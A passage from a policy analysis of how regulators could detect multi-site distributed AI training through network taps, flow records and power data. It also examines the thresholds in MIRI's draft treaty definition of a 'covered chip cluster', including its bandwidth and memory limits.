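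The most informative evidence is how the transfers relate to the computation. In the original DiLoCo, both sites stop training until the exchange is complete. Over a 10 Gbit/s link that takes 160 seconds, so power use would drop at both sites at once. A backup can run while training continues. Faults provide even stronger evidence. If site A has a hardware problem and needs 600 seconds for a round instead of 500, a DiLoCo partner has to wait 100 seconds for it, whereas a site that only exchanges backups with A would keep to its own schedule. After seeing several such delays spread from one site to the other, an observer could be fairly confident that the sites depended on each other.

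To see this, the observer needs measurements of the link as well as power readings or internal traffic from both sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, proposes power sensors for a related purpose, checking that a data centre's declared work accounts for all its computing.

Newer methods weaken most of these signs. In Streaming DiLoCo, sites keep training during an exchange, and in Decoupled DiLoCo, a fault at one site doesn't delay the others. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded far more than they uploaded and didn't connect to each other directly, so a rule that required equal two-way exchanges would have missed that run.

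### Weights on their way to users

Developers also send weights to the sites that run finished models. When a company releases a new version of the model in the running example, it sends 200 GB to every such site, perhaps on the same day, and then makes no similar transfer for weeks. Because this traffic is one-way and infrequent, it should be fairly easy to distinguish from joint training.

Reinforcement learning with remote generators is harder to classify. The generating machines download new weights every round, as in INTELLECT-2, and send back text, which is far less data. If a similar run with the 200 GB model delivered weights every 500 seconds, the outgoing traffic would again average 3.2 Gbit/s, and a meter might easily miss the returning text.

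Such a site is not part of the training cluster under the shared-state criterion, but it is under a criterion that includes feedback loops. Frequent weight deliveries would at least indicate that the site is doing more than serving an occasional new release, and an inspector could then ask what the site sends back.

False positives matter more when joint training is rare. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 pairs of sites, of which ten are training together. A test that detects all ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 30 pairs, 20 of them wrongly. This many errors would be tolerable if the agency then asked for records, but not if it shut the sites down. The 2% is invented, because no one has measured the real rate. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, lists the composition of the traffic that enters and leaves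 AI data centres as an open research question.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link, usually without interrupting it. Taps are an established technology. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps for lawful interception. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements involve installing taps in data centres, where they could capture the content of transfers, which flow records omit.

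The position of a tap determines what it can capture. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips, where links carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary, and taps between servers, where the rate is closer to 100 GB per second and the standards are more open. A tap at the edge of the data centre captures only the traffic entering or leaving the site, which is enough to tell whether two sites are exchanging updates. Edge taps are also the cheapest option. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their upfront cost would be less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre.

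Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap inside a data centre would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data as it passes. In the running example, the same drive would hold 42 minutes of one-way traffic between two DiLoCo sites. DiLoCo's low traffic keeps it under the speed thresholds, but it also makes it practical to record everything the sites exchange.

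Baker and colleagues propose that the taps log samples of the data passing between machines, including the small programs that the GPUs run. Computers that both sides trust would then check the samples against the operator's description of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes "digital perimeters", which record a cluster's traffic in a form that the operator cannot change later.

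Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have developed this approach into a specific design for the edge of a data centre. It works as follows:

1. The tap computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure computing facility.
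4. The facility checks the data against the operator's declarations and reports only the result.

If a fraction p of the records is falsely described, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Model updates would probably make up a much larger share of a site's outgoing traffic. If they made up 10% and the operator had described them as something else, 50 checks would have a 99.5% chance of finding a false record.

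An operator who says that the 200 GB transfers are backups would have to supply pieces of them, and the facility could compare these with the saved weights instead of guessing from traffic patterns. An outer gradient would not match the weights. But some methods send the weights themselves, as gossip replicas may do. The data would then match, and the verifier would have to find out whether the receiving site had used it in training.

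Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap for data centres that serve models to customers, and did not address training runs that span several sites. Cankaya writes that monitoring training may require either a perimeter around the whole cluster used for the run or taps that can capture the much faster traffic inside it. For a run that spans several sites, the first option is somewhat circular, because the verifier would need to know which sites belong to the run before drawing the perimeter. Tapping the edge of every large site would avoid this problem but require many more installations.

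### Secrecy and readiness

The methods differ in how much they reveal and in how soon anyone could use them:

| Method | What the verifier could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records from the network operator | Size, timing and layout of jobs | Cloud companies already use them to find faults |
| Edge tap that sends only hashes | Results of random checks | Design stage |
| Tap between servers | Whether samples of the internal data fit the declared work | Analysis method still missing |
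| Tap between chips | The same, in more detail | Also needs redesigned hardware |

Even flow records reveal private information about training jobs. LLMPrism used them to reconstruct the details that the platform's customers had chosen not to share, including how many GPUs each job used. A competitor could use such records to learn when a large run started and roughly how big the model was.

Taps that capture content raise more serious concerns, since the data may include model weights and customers' messages. Baker and colleagues point out that these taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys, which could weaken security. The devices might also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so both sides would have to examine the designs and the finished hardware. In the hash-based design, an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything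 the tap sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it sends only hashes. This privacy requires the operator to store data, and two DiLoCo sites in the running example would together generate about 69 terabytes a day.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. For taps inside the data centre, the central task is confirming from the logs that the machines ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they review need years of research before they can be used. They also doubt that anyone could reliably classify a determined government's computing work from outside measurements such as power use.

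Scher and Thiergart think restricting the links is more promising than interpreting the traffic. Their example, which resembles the fixed sets described earlier, is 128 chips with an external link just large enough for the text that a model reads and writes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from this kind of use. The limit would have to be far below the thresholds in the US definitions to prevent local-update training as well.

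An agency starting now would have to rely mainly on flow records and the usage data that cloud companies already collect for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the usage data as deployable today, but each company has data only on its own machines. If a developer rented its two sites from different companies, each company could report 200 GB leaving and arriving every 500 seconds, but the agency would have to combine their records to find out whether the sites paused at the same moments.

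## A draft treaty that combines several tests: the "covered chip cluster"

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement that counts AI chips as one cluster if they share a location, a fast enough connection or a common job. A cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it in a registered facility. The common-job test covers DiLoCo and other training over slow links, which the US definitions miss, but inspectors would find it hard to apply. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory, which restricts what each unregistered site can do but doesn't help identify which sites are working together.

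### What the agreement is for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those of more than 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

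Both limits apply to a training run wherever its chips are. The cluster definition helps enforce them, because inspectors can't check what chips are doing without knowing where they are. Owners would have to house covered clusters in declared facilities open to inspection, but they could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. Each country would keep a register of its clusters, including the connections between chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

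These duties are much heavier than the quarterly notice in the Commerce proposal, so wrongly counting two unrelated groups of chips as one cluster would do more harm under the treaty than under the US definitions.

### The three tests

A covered chip cluster has a total capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and its chips meet at least one of three conditions:

1. They are physically co-located.
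2. The total bandwidth between separate host machines is more than 25 Gbit/s.
3. They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The agreement defines its unit of capacity more precisely than the US texts do. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, without sparsity. For other precisions, the agreement multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each input, so an H100 gets about the same rating at 8 bits as at 16. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is roughly 1/6,300 of the 10^20 operations per second in the US definitions.

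The drafters evidently meant the definition to be narrower than its wording, which covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, this includes 17 unconnected H100s in 17 cities, which would make the three conditions redundant. But another article lets owners keep small stocks of chips outside registered facilities, provided they do not combine or network them into a covered cluster.

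Chips can count as co-located without being networked. One of the agreement's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. If three research groups at a university each owned one of these servers and never connected them, the building would still contain a covered cluster of 24 H100s, and all three groups would come under international monitoring. This is presumably because someone could connect the servers in an afternoon.

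The US texts left open whether to add up the connections between machines. The treaty's bandwidth test does add them, so four 10 Gbit/s connections between two machines count as 40 Gbit/s and exceed the 25 Gbit/s limit. It is less clear what to add up in a larger group. No two machines in INTELLECT-1 had close to 25 Gbit/s between them, but if each of its 14 machines had a 2 Gbit/s connection, an inspector who added them all up would get 28 Gbit/s. By the same method, any 26 households with 1 Gbit/s internet service would meet the test. Applying the limit to each pair of machines or sites makes more sense.

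### Why 16 chips and 25 Gbit/s

Scher and colleagues chose the number of chips to fit the limits on training. They assume that the chips calculate at 8-bit precision and achieve 50% of their theoretical maximum, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that speed, the owner of an unregistered site could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which is impractically long for a training run.

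The other reasons for 16 are practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this amount of hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. An appendix to the agreement sets out how long registration might take:

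| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Clusters of this size registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The schedule is weakest for clusters just under 100 H100s. They could reach 10^24 operations in about four months, but authorities might take up to two years to find them all. The treaty text is stricter, giving countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, which looks optimistic compared with the appendix.

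The 25 Gbit/s figure was also originally meant to keep the treaty from affecting ordinary people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a speed faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the networks that connect AI hardware. They assumed that training a dangerous model over consumer connections would be impractically slow.

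That assumption was already doubtful in November 2025, because simulations of Streaming DiLoCo published that January had put the requirement for a large model at about 5 Gbit/s or less. Sites with less computing speed also need less bandwidth, so a fixed limit is least effective for very small sites. Those are the only sites for which the bandwidth test matters in this agreement, because co-location alone covers larger ones.

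### A test of joint purpose

The third condition makes up for this weakness because it contains no number. It applies to chips that work together over a network of any speed, however seldom they exchange data. The table shows how the whole definition would classify some earlier cases and a few new ones:

| Case | Covered? | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites with 60,000 H100s each and a 10 Gbit/s link | Yes, even separately | Co-location |
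| Three unconnected eight-H100 servers in one building | Yes | Co-location |
| INTELLECT-1's 14 machines | Yes | Joint work |
| Three eight-H100 servers in different cities, each running part of one chatbot | Yes | Joint work |
| The same three servers with unrelated jobs and slow links | No | None |
| Experts trained on unconnected servers and combined afterwards | Probably not | None |

The condition also covers the machines that generated answers for INTELLECT-2, because they clearly performed a workload together with the central cluster. The shared-state criterion leaves these machines out.

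The drawback is that "workloads" can include more than training. Three servers that each hold part of a finished chatbot are clearly working together. It is less clear whether they are if each holds a complete copy and answers different users, as in many internet services. Volunteer projects that run scientific simulations on home computers might be covered too. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so between 50 and 160 home computers would exceed the limit if their graphics processors count as AI chips. It would be unreasonable to require their owners to move them all into a declared facility.

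Limiting the condition to training would avoid most of these results, but inspectors would then have to prove both that the machines were working together and that they were training. The agreement instead relies on its technical body, which can propose changes to definitions, though either the United States or China can veto them. A narrow exemption for scientific computing would probably be easier to administer than a general test of what each group of machines is for.

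A more serious difficulty is finding evidence of joint purpose. An inspector can establish the machines' location and bandwidth even if they are switched off, but joint purpose depends on what they were doing. A register updated every 90 days can keep track of buildings, but it can miss jobs that begin and end between two updates.

At a single small site, an inspector might see eight GPUs training a model, which is legal in itself. To show that they belong to a covered cluster, the inspector would need evidence from elsewhere, such as records of the exchanges or testimony from staff. Network monitoring could help, but even between large sites, it has trouble telling joint training from backups. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report on verification warns that indirect evidence of what chips are doing is hard to make robust against a determined adversary, especially as distributed training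 advances. It suggests using chips that log their own activity or attaching a simpler computer to each chip to monitor it. Neither would help with existing chips unless someone found and modified them.

The agreement also tries to slow the development of methods that make the bandwidth test obsolete. It restricts research on distributed training that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This might prevent further improvements, but DiLoCo and its successors have already been published.

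### The memory limit

Five months after publishing the agreement, MIRI amended the definition. The third condition already banned joint training over slow links, but MIRI concluded that the ban would be hard to enforce because the operator of a small site could deny being part of anything larger. A simulation based on published experiments suggested that unregistered sites could together train large models, and that a memory limit would make this much harder.

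Under the amended text, chips are covered if either their computing capacity or their accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 GB, so the new memory limit is 1,280 GB. The two limits differ because chips vary in how much memory they have for their speed. NVIDIA's H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB. Sixteen H200s, with 2,256 GB in total, would have been just within the original limit, but under the amendment an unregistered site can have only nine.

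Scher and colleagues had considered memory in 2025 and judged it less important than operations per second. That is reasonable for a site working alone, since its speed determines how long a large run takes. Ten sites working together can calculate ten times as fast as one, but their memory doesn't add up in the same way. In data parallelism, including DiLoCo, each site must hold everything needed to train a complete replica, so adding more sites of the same size doesn't make room for a larger model. A site with 1,280 GB has enough memory for a model of about 64 to 160 billion parameters.

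A memory limit makes joint training harder but doesn't prevent it, because sites can split a replica between them, as the GPUs in Orion-100B did. The sites then depend on each other within every training step, so slow links and failures disrupt training more.

The memory criterion doesn't show whether sites are training together, because a site has the same amount of memory whether it works alone or with a hundred others. A company that ran a finished chatbot on ten H200s would have to register, even if it trained nothing and worked with nobody else. The advantage is that MIRI replaced part of a hard question about how chips are used with one about memory, which an inspector can read from a chip's data sheet.

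The new wording still leaves some doubt about which memory counts. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type used in data-centre chips, while the definition uses the broader term "accelerator memory", which would include the ordinary memory on gaming cards. Someone would need 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each to exceed the limit, so few individuals would be affected either way.

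### Is 16 too low?

One reader objected online that the limit was needlessly strict. The reader estimated that the largest existing training runs use about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years at 16-bit precision and 50% utilization. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, a site of that size would need about 50 years to match those runs.

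The authors replied that the relevant figure is the agreement's own limit of 10^24 operations, which is 500 times lower. They also prefer to assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed. On those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about six months, which is a practical length for a training run, so 64 chips would be too many if the limit on training is right.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the limit on training. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they set the limit slightly below some near-frontier models of 2025 as a precaution. A government that considered those models safe could accept larger unregistered sites. A higher limit would also be closer to existing law. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the treaty's limit of 10^24, California's threshold is 100 times that limit,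 and neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

Others might want a lower number. The agreement mentions a possible reduction to 8 H100s. An earlier version of the definitions appears in *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. A footnote there describes 16 as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit". With 8 H100s, a run of 10^24 operations would take four years.

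### Better tests or smaller units?

A regulator who can't tell which sites are training together can either improve the coupling criterion, for instance with better monitoring or a more precise definition of joint work, or lower the size threshold for registration so far that the criterion matters less.

Defining clusters as small units is enough to cover the largest developers, because their sites exceed the limit individually. Under MIRI's agreement, the two sites with 60,000 H100s each must both register even if the link between them is slow, and inspectors can then ask what the sites are doing together. The coupling criterion affects registration only for groups of sites that are each below the limit. Halving the limit doubles the number of such sites needed for a joint run of a given speed, and each site involves purchases, maintenance and people who might report it.

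MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers therefore recommends combining limits on unregistered hardware with chip tracking and whistleblower programmes. The joint-purpose condition would still matter if a whistleblower revealed a joint run, because it would establish that the participants had broken the rules even though each site was legal by itself.

The drawback is that authorities have to find many more sites. Scher and colleagues expect to locate clusters of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, using satellite images and power consumption among other evidence. For clusters of 100 H100s, those two methods no longer help, and investigators would depend more on sales records, interviews and informants. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be a sufficient response to distributed training. If it isn't, Barnett proposes lowering the maximum size of unregistered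 clusters, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

If algorithms improve, the limit on cluster size also has to keep falling to provide the same protection. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after three. At the highest, it would have to fall below 1 within the first year. This is one reason the agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware. A law that only required registration would not restrict this research, so its limit would gradually provide less protection.

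If governments registered every chip, they would not need to define a cluster to decide who must report. Scher and colleagues instead ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because they expect few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for once all the clusters are registered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a more general objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. This overstates the difficulty of registering large data centres, which are few and conspicuous, but the objection is more convincing against a rule that covers home computers whenever they share a task.

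For a domestic reporting law, a unit between the two extremes may be the best choice. Chaudhry's suggested threshold of 10^19 operations per second is about 10,000 H100s, and authorities can find clusters of that size without searching university buildings. The threshold would exempt small research clusters, but it would not reveal a joint run spread across many smaller sites. That gap is probably acceptable in a reporting law aimed at the leading developers, but it is unacceptable in an agreement meant to prevent every run above 10^24 operations.
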